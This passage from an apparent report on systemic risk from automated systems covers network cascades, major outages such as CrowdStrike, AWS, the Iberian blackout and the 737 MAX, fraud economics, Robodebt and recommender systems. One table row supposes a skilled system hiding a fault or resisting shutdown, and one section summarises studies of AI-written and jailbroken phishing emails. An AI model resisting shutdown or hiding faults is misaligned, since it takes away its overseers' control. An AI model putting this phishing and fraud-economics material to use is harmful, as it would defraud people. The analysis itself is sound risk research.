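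Infections, by contrast, spread more easily when there are more links, because one contact can pass on a disease however many healthy neighbours a person has. The comparison in *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014) implies this. A computer worm spreads like an infection, and so does an instruction that one AI agent copies to the next. A program that reacts to the average behaviour of many others is more like one of Watts's units, so extra links may steady it.

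Watts also found that variety among units has mixed effects. When units differ in their thresholds, cascades occur in a wider range of networks, because some units topple easily and may still be well connected. When units differ in their number of links, random shocks spread less, but a shock to one of the best-connected units becomes more dangerous. Varied systems are usually less correlated than a monoculture (a population that relies on the same model, code or supplier), but Watts's result suggests they could still be more open to cascades.

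### Speed

The loss from a continuing fault is the rate of harm multiplied by the time it takes to stop it. The rate is the number of systems times the harmful actions each one takes per minute times the cost of each action. Suppose 1,000 systems each make one $20 mistake a minute, for a total loss of $20,000 a minute, and their operators look for the cause before disconnecting them, as Knight Capital did. If the operators take ten minutes to notice the fault, twenty to find the cause and five to disconnect the systems, they lose $700,000. Disconnecting the systems first would reduce the loss to $300,000.

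Checking every action in advance is slow and expensive. A reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each action can approve two a minute, so the 1,000 systems would need 500 reviewers at all times, even if each took only one action a minute. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists as a separate risk factor that AI agents act faster, and on a larger scale, than people can properly review.

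Delay does far more harm when a cascade is growing. Stopping it after 15 minutes instead of 20 prevents a quarter of the damage if damage accumulates at a constant rate, but about 97 per cent if the total doubles every minute.

The multiplication works only when harm comes in many small pieces. If one action can do large-scale, irreversible damage, stopping the system afterwards does not help. Nagaraj and Lee prove that detection cannot replace prevention in such cases if no reviewer can intercept the action before it takes effect. They concede that whether a reviewer can do so depends on how the system is built, and that a review able to block some of these actions would partly substitute for prevention.

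### Recovery and connections that absorb shocks

The models so far leave out most of the ways a group of systems can resist harm, apart from the operators' response to failed attempts. For example, failed systems often restart. Suppose a failed system brings down another every ten minutes while it is down. If it restarts after five minutes, R is 0.5 and the expected total is two failures. If it takes nine minutes to restart, the expected total is ten, and if it takes eleven, R exceeds 1. Units in Watts's model never recover, so it is a poor guide to systems that restart within seconds.

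People and programs also adapt during an event, which can change r and R. A trader who sees prices falling for no reason may buy, which lowers R. Other traders may withdraw, as many did in the flash crash, leaving fewer buyers for the next sale.

Connections can also absorb a shock. *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi, 2015) models banks that lend to one another. When losses are small, the safest arrangement is for every bank to owe equal amounts to all the others, because each then bears a small part of any loss. The most fragile is a ring, in which each bank owes everything to a single neighbour. When losses are large, dense connections spread the damage, and banks do better in separate groups with few links between them.

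In a simplified example, ten banks each have $10 million to spare, and one of them loses $55 million. It uses up its $10 million and fails, leaving its creditors to bear the other $45 million. If the other nine banks share this equally, they lose $5 million each and survive. If the banks are linked in a ring, where each failed bank passes its remaining loss to the next, four more fail before the loss is small enough for the next one to absorb. If the banks are split into two separate groups of five, the other four banks in the affected group lose $11.25 million each and also fail.

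Now suppose the first bank loses $145 million. If all ten banks are connected, the other nine would have to bear $15 million each, and all ten fail. With two separate groups, five fail and five survive, and the depositors of the failed banks bear more of the loss.

Acemoglu and colleagues say this supports a conjecture by Andrew Haldane, then at the Bank of England, that dense financial networks are "robust-yet-fragile". Watts used almost the same phrase for his networks, but the mechanism is different.

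### Which quantities depend on one system's skill

Only some of the quantities in these models are properties of a single system.

| Quantity | How one system's skill affects it |
|---|---|
| Chance of failure, p | Directly. Skill usually makes mistakes rarer, but it makes deliberate attempts at harm more likely to succeed. |
| Number of actions, n, or of systems, N | Not directly. Owners decide how many systems to run and how often. |
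| Correlation, r | It cannot be read off one system, because it describes a pair. |
| Further failures, R | In part. A tester can measure how one system reacts to a neighbour's failure, but not how many neighbours it will have. |
| Rate of harm | In part. Speed belongs to the system, but its owner decides its authority and the number of copies. |
| Time to stop | Mostly a matter for operators, unless a system is skilled enough to hide a fault or resist a shutdown. |

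A capability ceiling most directly limits deliberate attempts to cause harm. If no system can carry out a certain harmful act, even ten million independent attempts will all fail. But low skill does not make mistakes rarer, and it has little or no direct effect in the other rows.

A system's skill can still influence the group indirectly. Owners are likely to run more copies of a system that works well. More skilled systems may also behave more alike, as Ross and colleagues found with the more capable language models in a trading experiment.

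## How have simple automated systems failed together outside finance?

Outside finance, simple automated systems have crashed millions of office computers, blacked out two countries and brought down two airliners. Official or company investigators have explained how each failure happened. The causes of a cluster of American outages in November 2026 are less certain, and powerful AI models may have contributed indirectly to some of them.

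### A shared component: CrowdStrike, July 2024

On 19 July 2024, about 8.5 million Windows computers crashed because of the same faulty update to Falcon, a security program made by the American company CrowdStrike. Falcon watches for signs of hacking from inside the core of the operating system, so a fault in it can crash the whole computer. CrowdStrike regularly sends Falcon new detection rules.

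CrowdStrike published a root cause analysis that August. One type of rule had 21 fields, but Falcon supplied only 20 values to compare with them. For months this did no harm, because every rule of that type accepted anything in the last field, so Falcon never read it. A new rule on 19 July required a specific value in that field. When Falcon tried to read the missing 21st value, the computer crashed. CrowdStrike's checking tool had passed the rule because it was written on the assumption that Falcon would supply 21 values.

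CrowdStrike sent the rule to all its customers at once and withdrew it after 78 minutes. The withdrawal protected computers that had been switched off, but many of the others crashed each time they restarted, before they could download a correction. Technicians had to repair many of these by hand. At 15 minutes each, 8.5 million repairs would take about 2.1 million hours. Ten days later, CrowdStrike reported that about 99 per cent of its Windows customers' machines were back online.

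The outage was almost purely a common-cause failure. Microsoft estimated that the update hit fewer than 1 per cent of Windows computers, but these included machines at airlines, hospitals and banks. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. Parametrix, which models outages for insurers, estimated that the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, had direct losses of $5.4 billion.

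### Two automations in conflict: Amazon Web Services, October 2025

On the night of 19 October 2025, two copies of a maintenance program at Amazon Web Services, the largest provider of cloud computing, interfered with each other and made DynamoDB, a major database, unreachable. Other computers find DynamoDB by looking up its address in an online directory. One Amazon program regularly writes a new plan for the directory entries, and three identical copies of a second program apply the plans, so that the work continues if one copy fails.

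According to Amazon's summary of the event, one copy had fallen far behind and was still working on an old plan after another copy had put a much newer one into effect. The slow copy had checked at the start that its plan was newer than the one in use, but that check was now out of date, and it replaced the newer plan with the old one. The fast copy then ran its usual clean-up, which deletes plans much older than its own, and so deleted the plan that was now in use. This removed every address for the database in Amazon's Northern Virginia region and left the directory in a state that none of the copies could repair.

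Engineers restored the addresses by hand after just over two and a half hours, but by then other services were failing too. Amazon's system for managing its physical servers relies on DynamoDB to keep a temporary lease on each one, and many leases had expired. When DynamoDB recovered, the system had so many leases to renew at once that some expired again before it finished. Customers could not reliably start new virtual servers until the following afternoon, about 14 hours after the first fault.

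Downdetector, a website where people report outages, received more than 17 million reports. CyberCube, which models cyber risk for insurers, estimated insured losses of $38 million to $581 million, a range too wide for much more than a rough comparison with CrowdStrike. Amazon switched off both directory programs worldwide until it could correct the flaw. Testing a single copy would not have revealed the problem, because it required two copies, an unusual delay and a clean-up at the wrong moment.

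### Protective devices in sequence: the Iberian blackout, April 2025

Protective relays disconnect power plants from the grid when the voltage goes too high, to prevent damage to equipment. On 28 April 2025, so many plants in Spain disconnected that the electricity supply of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed. In its final report, published in March 2026, the expert panel of ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, blamed a combination of factors, including oscillations in the grid, weak voltage control and the rapid disconnection of generators.

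In the half hour before the collapse, power swung back and forth across the grid. Operators damped these swings by reducing exports to France and connecting more lines inside Spain, but both steps also raised the voltage. Many solar and wind plants could not help lower it because they ran at a fixed ratio of ordinary power to reactive power, a form of electrical flow that does no useful work but affects voltage.

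At 12:32:57 p.m. a transformer near Granada tripped, disconnecting plants that were generating 355 megawatts. Plants near Badajoz generating about 730 megawatts disconnected 19 seconds later, and another 930 megawatts followed within about two seconds. The plants had been absorbing reactive power, which holds voltage down, so each disconnection raised the voltage and caused more relays to trip. The Iberian grid had collapsed within 27 seconds of the first disconnection.

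No operator could have diagnosed the problem and responded in 27 seconds. Automatic emergency plans cut off some customers to balance the lost generation. But such plans mainly address a shortage of power, and cutting demand tends to raise voltage. The panel regarded the event as the first known European blackout caused by a cascade of excess voltage.

Grid operators restored supply in Portugal shortly after midnight and in Spain by about 4 a.m. Spain's main employers' association estimated the economic loss at €1.6 billion, and news reports linked at least seven deaths in Spain to the blackout. The Spanish government's investigation found that some plants disconnected before the voltage reached the legal limit. Relays that disconnected plants at the correct limit protected those plants but made the problem worse for the rest of the grid.

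### The same flaw in a whole fleet: the Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing gave every 737 MAX a control program called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The aircraft's large engines tended to push its nose up in some manoeuvres, and MCAS countered this by tilting the horizontal tail to bring the nose down. It acted when a sensor showed that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight.

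An early version of MCAS acted only when it detected high acceleration as well as a steep angle. Boeing removed the acceleration condition when it extended MCAS to slower flight, and raised the limit on each movement of the tail from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. If the pilot corrected the movement but the sensor still showed a steep angle, MCAS acted again after five seconds. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and react within about four seconds. A 2020 report by a committee of the US House of Representatives found that, in a simulator test years earlier, a Boeing pilot had taken more than ten seconds to react and judged the result catastrophic.

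On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a replacement angle-of-attack sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS, an automated flight-control system, pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the sea, killing all 189 people on board. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Indonesia's transport safety investigators identified nine contributing factors, including the reliance on one sensor, the faulty calibration and incomplete maintenance records.

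The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then estimated that, without a correction, the fleet might suffer about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime. It warned pilots about the failure but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. On 10 March 2019, a sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 gave false readings soon after take-off, MCAS again forced the nose down, and all 157 people on board died. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX on 13 March, 135 days after the first crash and after many other countries had done so. It lifted the ban 20 months later. Boeing estimated its costs at more than $18 billion.

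MCAS did not fail across the fleet at once, because each crash also required a faulty sensor on that aircraft. The risk was more like a rare error recurring than like the CrowdStrike outage. Boeing's revised version compares both sensors and acts only once per event, which makes it slightly more capable than the original and much safer.

### The American outages of November 2026

At about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 13 November 2026, radar and radio links became unreliable at 17 of the 22 centres that direct high-altitude flights over the United States. The FAA stopped departures nationwide until 8:15 p.m., the longest such halt since the attacks of 11 September 2001. Its administrator, Bryan Bedford, told Congress on 1 December that the cause was the bad installation of a new router (MPR News, *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router*, 2026).

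Bedford traced the problem to a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas. A technician from L3Harris, the contractor that runs the FAA's communications network, had tried and failed to install a new router there on 21 October. He tried again on 13 November, unaware that the main fibre-optic line was faulty. When the router would not configure properly, he forced the installation, and the router flooded the network with messages over a backup copper line. *What we know about what caused the FAA's nationwide ground stop* (Scribner, 2026) reports that the FAA counted 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, which overwhelmed older equipment. The network stabilised after L3Harris blocked traffic from El Dorado and from a second site in Texas.

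The companies disagree about the cause. L3Harris blames an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by a recent switch from copper wire to fibre. Hindustan Times' *Trump Administration Turns Up Heat on Contractor Behind Nationwide Ground Stop* reports that Cisco, which made the overwhelmed routers, found that L3Harris had placed routers with a certain broadcasting feature at the edge of the network instead of at its centre, where they belonged, and had been slow to detect the trouble. The owner of Juniper, which made the new router, replied that the device had worked as L3Harris configured it. In all three accounts, the routers could each have followed their instructions and still been unable to work together safely in that arrangement. The transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, blamed L3Harris and on 2 December asked his department's inspector general to investigate.

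KSL's *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed to prevent air traffic control* reports that Duffy told senators his department had expected work at such a remote site to have little or no effect on national air traffic. Airlines cancelled more than 18,000 flights over three days, disrupting travel for over 1.5 million passengers, according to The Straits Times' *L3Harris refuses to turn over logs from November ground stop issue*. About 3,500 aircraft already in the air landed safely. Stopping departures was expensive, but it gave controllers a safe way to reduce traffic while technicians looked for the fault.

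A day earlier, on 12 November, Microsoft's email service had failed for almost 24 hours. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes the failure to a hidden defect in Windows that affected only the gateway servers through which customers reach their mail. A fix that Microsoft began deploying in July had introduced the defect. Three ordinary conditions exposed it: some servers were offline for maintenance, traffic from the Teams messaging service had moved to the email gateways, and North American use was at its daily peak.

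During a global Microsoft outage, about 14 per cent of the servers were offline, which alone would increase the load on each remaining server by about 16 per cent. When the extra load made some servers unresponsive, automatic software sent their traffic to the others, and those began to fail as well. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors* reports that more than 80 per cent of the gateway servers stopped responding within two hours. If the remaining fifth had received all the traffic, each server would have carried five times its usual load. A separate fault stopped the barriers between parts of the network from containing the failure.

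Microsoft's earlier load tests had missed the defect because they used different traffic and older machines, which had fewer processor cores and were less vulnerable. Recovery was slow for a similar reason to Amazon's, since waiting traffic overwhelmed servers as soon as they returned. El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* reports that engineers also had to restart each server twice to install the fix. Microsoft found no permanently lost business messages and ruled out a cyberattack and AI tools as causes.

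Other operators published much less about their failures. On 16 November JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, reported a software bug that slowed transactions for several hours, including other banks' transactions with its customers. An FBI official traced the bug to software the bank had released that morning, according to Outlook India's *JPMorgan Chase Outage*. On 17 November Apple blamed an outage on an internal update it did not describe. The same day, the National Security Agency (NSA) attributed trouble on its classified internal network to routine maintenance.

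### Were the November outages connected?

Some officials thought the outages shared a background cause, which was that organisations were installing too many security patches too quickly. AI models had found thousands of software flaws in the preceding months, and attackers can use similar models to work out from a patch how to exploit the flaw in unpatched systems. This gives organisations a strong reason to install patches before fully testing them. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* that Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, said companies were patching on a much larger scale than before.

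Some evidence supports this account for the NSA and the banks. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, told Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*, that badly installed patches were linked to both cases. Forlini also cites a *Washington Sun* report that bank chief executives and the NSA had told Congress the same thing. But this evidence is second-hand, and neither JPMorgan's nor the NSA's public statement mentioned a security patch. The account does not fit the air traffic control case, which was triggered by a router upgrade. It also fits the Microsoft case poorly, because the faulty fix was more than three months old and the company has not connected it with a rush to patch.

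Any outages that patching did cause are not a pure case of weak systems. The payment software and internal networks that failed had no unusual skill, but highly skilled AI models had created much of the pressure to change them. Bank of America, for example, had hired 1,000 contractors, in addition to 3,000 of its own staff, to repair flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model exposed.

Other experts thought the timing was a coincidence. Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer at the software company Honeycomb, told Walker (2026) in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* that the incidents had very little in common and that cascading failures had been happening for decades. But T.J. Marlin, who runs a technology company, said in the Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’* that pure coincidence across so many critical systems was "statistically improbable". He suspected a shared supplier, update or other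 dependency.

Outage counts give Marlin's argument only limited support. Walker reports that Downdetector received nearly 6 million American problem reports in the week ending 16 November, the highest weekly total in a year. That figure mainly reflects how many people were affected, and a single Microsoft failure can produce a huge number of reports. There had been only three major outages over the previous 30 days, compared with a typical five.

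If major outages occur independently at a rate of five every 30 days, three or more will fall in the same week about 11 per cent of the time, and six or more about 0.1 per cent of the time. The *Los Angeles Times* listed six failures, but one was in the NSA's network, which the public cannot use and would not report to Downdetector. After the first few failures, journalists were probably also more willing to report others they would normally have ignored. The monthly count is too small to rule out a moderate increase in the underlying rate, which could still produce a month with three outages.

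Both explanations can be true, because pressure to patch could make failures at many organisations correlated even though each had its own technical fault.

### What the cases have in common, and what they cannot show

In most of these cases, the flaw had existed for some time before it caused trouble. CrowdStrike's missing value, Microsoft's defect and the weakness in MCAS each became dangerous only when a particular rule, workload or sensor reading appeared. Engineers had tested all three systems, but not under the conditions in which they failed.

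Protective features also caused much of the damage. Falcon guards computers against attack, MCAS was supposed to make the aircraft easier to control, and relays protect power plants. Amazon ran extra copies of its directory program in case one failed, and Microsoft redirected traffic so that customers would not notice a broken server. These cases all fit Perrow's warning that safeguards add new ways to fail, but they do not show that the systems would be safer without safeguards. Without relays, for example, power plants would sometimes suffer damage that takes months to repair.

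The cases differ most in how much a quick response could have helped. The Iberian collapse took 27 seconds, so only better settings or faster automatic controls could have limited it. CrowdStrike's engineers reacted within 78 minutes, but repairs still took days. Regulators had more than four months to ground the 737 MAX after the first crash, and doing so would have prevented the second. MCAS was the only one of these systems to cause hundreds of deaths directly, because the pilots had no safe state to fall back on once the aircraft was diving.

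These cases cannot show how often simple systems fail together, because people investigate and write about the failures. A fair estimate would also need a count of comparable systems that ran without trouble. L3Harris, for example, reports that it had completed similar upgrades at thousands of sites without disrupting air traffic. Hidden defects and imperfect tests are common in large software systems, including many that never cause a disaster, so finding them after an accident does not show how dangerous they usually are.

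It would also need a count of near misses, which often go unrecorded. The day before the Lion Air crash, the same aircraft had the same fault on a flight from Bali to Jakarta. A third pilot in the cockpit helped the crew, who switched off the motor that moved the tail and landed safely. The captain did not mention switching off the motor in the maintenance report, and the next crew took off without knowing about it.

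## How much harm comes from repeating a small fraud or a small error millions of times?

Repetition can do harm on a national scale without any chain reaction. Between 2015 and 2019, for example, the Australian government used one faulty formula to collect about A$751 million unlawfully from some 381,000 people. Small losses from automated fraud add up in the same way, but it is much harder to tell what share of all fraud losses is due to automation.

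### When an attempt at fraud pays

Sending fraudulent messages is profitable when the average message brings in more than it costs to send. Suppose one message in 100,000 succeeds and each victim loses $500, so the average message brings in half a cent. At one cent each, a million messages cost $10,000 and bring in $5,000 from ten victims. At a tenth of a cent each, they cost $1,000 and make a profit of $4,000. A fraudster who would not have sent the messages at the higher price now has reason to, and ten people lose $500 each even though the messages are no more persuasive.

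When messages become cheaper to send, the number of extra victims depends on how likely the people not already targeted are to fall for the fraud. Suppose a fraudster can reach three groups of a million people, and the chance that a person falls for the message is 1 in 10,000 in the first group, 1 in 100,000 in the second and 1 in a million in the third. At one cent a message, only the first group is worth targeting, and 100 people lose money. At a hundredth of a cent, all three groups are worth targeting, but the total rises only to 111. If all three million people had a 1 in 100,000 chance, the same price cut would raise the number of victims from zero to 30.

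For many frauds, sending the message takes little effort. In *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They are From Nigeria?* (2012), Cormac Herley considered why fraudsters tell a story that most people recognise at once as a scam. His explanation, as StatsChat's *Why Nigeria?* (2012) summarises it, is that dealing with people who reply takes the most effort. Some realise it is a scam and drop out without paying, after the fraudster has spent hours on them. An absurd story puts these people off at the start.

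Suppose answering each reply costs a fraudster $20 in working time. A believable story draws 1,000 replies, and 20 of those people pay $500, so the fraudster spends $20,000 and takes in $10,000. An absurd story draws only 100 replies, but 10 of those people pay, for a profit of $3,000. If software could hold the conversations for $1 a reply, the believable story would earn $9,000 and the absurd one $4,900. The fraudster would switch to the believable story and the number of victims would double, even if the software were no more persuasive than a person.

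Herley treats the choice of targets as a classification problem, like a medical test that produces false positives. Let d be the share of people who would eventually pay, t the share of those people whom the fraudster pursues, and f the share of everyone else whom he pursues by mistake. If each victim brings a net gain G and each failed attempt costs C, the fraud pays when

d × t × G > (1 − d) × f × C.

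If a fraudster gains $480 from each payer and loses $20 on each failed attempt, and one person in 1,000 would pay, the fraudster must be about 42 times as likely to pursue a payer as a non-payer to break even. If only one person in 100,000 would pay, the ratio rises to about 4,200. Few selection methods can reach that ratio without missing most of the people who would have paid, so Herley concludes that the share of potential victims worth attacking drops dramatically as they become rarer. Cutting the cost of a failed attempt to $1 lowers the required ratio from 4,200 to about 200. Herley's model shows that an absurd story can be profitable, but not that fraudsters choose it for this reason.

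Defenders can make this kind of fraud unprofitable by filtering out most of the messages. If filters stop 99 of every 100 messages in the first example, only one message in ten million succeeds, and the fraud loses money once each message costs more than 0.005 cents.

### What the loss figures can show

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, with reported losses of $20.877 billion, according to its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). Losses were 26 per cent higher than in 2024.

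Little of this money came from small frauds. Phishing and spoofing, in which criminals pose as a trusted sender, made up 19 per cent of complaints but only 1 per cent of losses, at about $1,100 per complaint. Phishing can also be the first step in a larger crime that the FBI counts under another heading. Cryptocurrency investment fraud caused the largest losses, with 61,559 complaints totalling $7.2 billion, or about $117,000 each. The FBI reports that criminal groups in Southeast Asia run most of these frauds and force victims of human trafficking to do the work. The largest losses therefore still depend heavily on human labour. Herley's analysis suggests that fraud based on long conversations would spread if software made those conversations cheaper.

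In this report, the FBI counted AI-related complaints separately for the first time. It recorded 22,364 complaints, with losses of $893 million, about 4 per cent of total losses. Investment fraud accounted for $632 million of that. The FBI reports that fraudsters use AI to quickly generate thousands of differently worded conversations and to imitate the faces and voices of well-known people.

These figures cannot show how much money people lost because of AI. They may be too low, because victims may not know that a program wrote the messages. The FBI takes the gap between the $632 million and the more than $8 billion lost to all investment fraud as a sign that many victims do not realise how far AI was involved, but there would be the same gap if most of these frauds involved no AI. The figures could also be too high, because some fraudsters who used AI would have taken the money without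 it. The data cover only one year, so they cannot show a trend, and they have no separate category for ordinary automation, such as programs that send messages in bulk.

The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, gives a higher estimate that tries to allow for unreported crime. beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) reports that the group put the true loss in 2025 at $148.2 billion, including $80.7 billion involving cryptocurrency, and losses to AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion. All three figures are about 7.1 times the FBI's, so the group seems to have multiplied each FBI figure by the same factor. If so, its AI estimate has the same weaknesses as the FBI's and can't serve as an independent check on it.

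### Experiments with AI-written phishing

Controlled experiments give better evidence about AI's effect, though on a narrower question. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023) reports how many of 112 recruited participants clicked a link in emails sent to them. Generic phishing emails drew clicks from 19 to 28 per cent of recipients, and emails written by GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, drew clicks from 30 to 44 per cent. Emails that people designed by hand, using a set of rules called the V-Triad, drew clicks from 69 to 79 per cent.

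A year later, the gap between AI and human experts had closed. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) describes an experiment with 101 participants in four groups. Generic emails had a click rate of 12 per cent. Personalised emails written by human experts reached 54 per cent, as did emails that an AI tool researched and wrote by itself. AI emails that a person had checked and adjusted reached 56 per cent.

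With about 25 people in each group, the margin of error around 54 per cent is roughly 20 points either way. The AI tool and the experts could therefore differ substantially in effectiveness, but both clearly did better than generic emails. The tool was also much quicker than the experts. An expert who spends half an hour on each target can write about 16 emails in a working day, while a program's output depends mainly on how much computing its owner pays for.

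For *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025), Fred Heiding and Simon Lermen tested AI-written phishing emails on 108 older volunteers, and about 11 per cent clicked. That is far below the 54 per cent in the other study, but the two studies used different people and emails, so the difference is weak evidence of whether AI has become better or worse at deception.

All three studies measured clicks rather than financial losses. After clicking, the victim may still close the page, or a bank may block the payment. The 2023 experiment also found that language models were good at recognising malicious emails, including ones that were not obviously suspicious. If email providers use such models as filters, AI makes malicious emails less likely to succeed as well as cheaper to write. These experiments cannot show which effect is larger outside a laboratory.

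### Robodebt: one formula applied to everyone

An error in a government department's program can take people's money far more reliably than a fraud can, because the department can collect it directly, while a fraudster has to persuade each victim to pay.

Australian welfare payments depend on a person's earnings each fortnight, but the program that became known as Robodebt used the tax office's figure for the whole year. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the program divided that figure by 26 and compared the result with what the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits. If the average was higher, the department asked the person to prove that they had not under-reported their income, and demanded repayment if they failed to do so.

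Someone might earn A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lose the job and claim benefits for the second half, truthfully reporting no income. Averaged over the year, that is A$1,000 a fortnight, so the program would attribute A$1,000 of undeclared income to each of the 13 fortnights on benefits. Averaging gives the right answer only for people whose pay never varies. Peter Whiteford, a professor at the Australian National University, found in official data that almost no recipients with earnings had completely stable earnings, according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*.

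Officials had evidence of this before they launched the scheme. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) describes an internal analysis from 2014, which found that just over 95 per cent of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amount staff worked out by hand. A difference could be small or go either way, so this does not mean that 95 per cent of people owed nothing. Officials had also used averaging before, but rarely, and usually with the recipient's agreement and other evidence that their income was regular. Robodebt removed those checks and applied the formula to hundreds of thousands of people.

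Reversing the burden of proof turned wrong calculations into debts, because people owed the money unless they could disprove it. Suppose a department sends 400,000 letters, half of them mistaken, and 30 per cent of the people wrongly accused disprove the debt. The other 140,000 mistaken debts stand. If the department had to prove each debt from payslips, people wrongly accused would owe nothing, even if they never answered the letter.

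Disproving a Robodebt could be very hard. The department pursued supposed overpayments going back to the 2010–11 tax year, so people might need payslips from a job they had left years earlier. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes letters that did not explain how a debt had arisen and, during some periods, gave no phone number. People often could not settle the matter by phone or at an office.

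In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, Justice Beach (2026) put the debts that the government unlawfully claimed from about 433,000 people at no less than A$1.763 billion. The average was about A$4,100 each. The government recovered A$751 million, partly by taking money from people's later benefits, tax refunds and bank accounts.

Robodebt, which the royal commission called "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", ran for more than four years, although a tribunal repeatedly rejected averaging as proof of a debt. A government lawyer warned in 2014 that the method might be unlawful, but the 2015 cabinet proposal did not mention averaging. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one official had misled another department while preparing the proposal, and that a second had misled the Ombudsman, who investigated the scheme in 2017 and found it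 consistent with the law. The anti-corruption commission cleared four others of corrupt conduct. The government stopped raising debts by averaging alone only after its Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that parts of the process were unlawful.

Robodebt failed because of people as well as its formula. The program could only divide and compare figures, and it did so as designed. Officials and ministers authorized it to create debts, and some officials concealed evidence that might have led others to stop it.

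### MiDAS: automated findings of fraud

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to look for discrepancies between claimants' and employers' records. The system sometimes made a mistake similar to Robodebt's by spreading a worker's earnings evenly over three months, where Robodebt had spread them over a year. The agency then sent the claimant a questionnaire, often through an online account they no longer checked. If the claimant didn't answer within about ten days, MiDAS could record a finding of fraud without any staff member looking at the case. The penalty could be four times the supposed overpayment, and the agency could take it from wages and tax refunds.

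The agency stopped making fully automated fraud findings in 2015 and later reviewed its decisions. Of 40,195 findings that MiDAS had made alone, 85 per cent were wrong. An earlier review of 22,427 cases had put the error rate at 93 per cent. Of another 22,589 findings in which staff were involved, 44 per cent were wrong. In total, about 44,000 findings of fraud were false. Some of the people wrongly accused may still have been overpaid because of an honest mistake.

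The lower error rate among cases that staff had handled suggests that human review helped, though those cases may have been clearer to begin with. But having a person handle a case after a program has flagged it is a weak safeguard if nearly half of the findings are still wrong. In 2022 Michigan agreed to pay $20 million to settle a lawsuit by people whose money it had seized.

### Does it matter that the loss is spread over many people?

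A large total need not be a catastrophe if each person bears only a small part of it. The losses reported to the FBI equal roughly $150 per American household and less than 0.1 per cent of the country's yearly output. They did not cause a bank to fail or interrupt the supply of food or power. A government can also return money, unlike most other things people lose. Australia cancelled the unlawful debts and repaid what it had collected, and the 2026 settlement added A$475 million in compensation.

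But the losses fall much less evenly than an average over all households would imply. The average complaint to the FBI involved $20,699, and 12,444 people aged 60 or over each reported losing more than $100,000. In Australia, the government recovered an average of about A$2,000 per person. A single adult on the basic unemployment payment then received about A$530 a fortnight, so the average amount recovered equalled more than seven weeks of that payment.

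The work of correcting an error also falls on the people least able to do it. Gathering old payslips takes about as long for a small debt as for a large one. If it takes 12 hours and a person values that time at A$25 an hour, contesting a debt costs A$300, so paying a false debt of A$200 makes financial sense. People who have moved often, held several short jobs or have no computer at home need even more time, and in Robodebt they were also likely to have the irregular earnings that the formula got wrong.

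Repayment came too late for some people. Justice Beach wrote that there were many documented deaths connected to the assertion of a Robodebt, though he gave no total. The settlement covers relatives who developed a psychiatric illness after such a death.

Neither Robodebt nor MiDAS threatened the functioning of a whole society, but because the burden was uneven, the total sum is a poor measure of how badly people were hurt. Spreading a loss thinly can also make it last longer, because each victim has little reason to fight and officials see only scattered complaints. Knight Capital's staff, by contrast, noticed within minutes that something was wrong because all the losses fell on one firm.

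## Do recommender systems cause large harm through their reach?

Recommender systems choose which posts, videos or products each user sees first. Experiments show that they can greatly change what people see and slightly change their opinions. The most serious accusation is that Facebook played a part in the mass violence of 2017 against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority in Myanmar. Nobody has measured how much Facebook's ranking contributed to it.

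### How a recommender works

When someone opens a social media app, a recommender collects candidate posts. For each one, it uses past behaviour to estimate how likely the user is to take certain actions, such as liking it, replying, or watching a video to the end. It multiplies each probability by a weight the company has chosen, adds up the results, and puts the posts with the highest totals first. It then records what the user does and bases later estimates partly on that record. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports that Twitter's recommender predicted ten kinds of engagement in April 2023, including whether a user would linger on a tweet for at least two minutes.

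Suppose a company ranks posts by their expected likes and replies, counting a like as 1 point and a reply as 10. A calm post has a 5 per cent chance of a like and a 0.5 per cent chance of a reply, so it scores 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10. An insulting post has a 3 per cent chance of a like and a 2 per cent chance of a reply, so it scores 0.03 + 0.20 = 0.23. The insulting post ranks higher, although fewer people would like it. The ranking program needs only counts of likes and replies to produce this result, not information about politics or violence.

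A recommender's early mistakes can last because it learns from behaviour that its own ranking produced. Suppose it shows two equally good videos to ten people each, and each viewer has a 10 per cent chance of clicking. Each video then has a 35 per cent chance of getting no clicks. If only one video gets any clicks, a program that always shows the video with the better record will never show the other again, so it will never collect the data that would correct its estimate.

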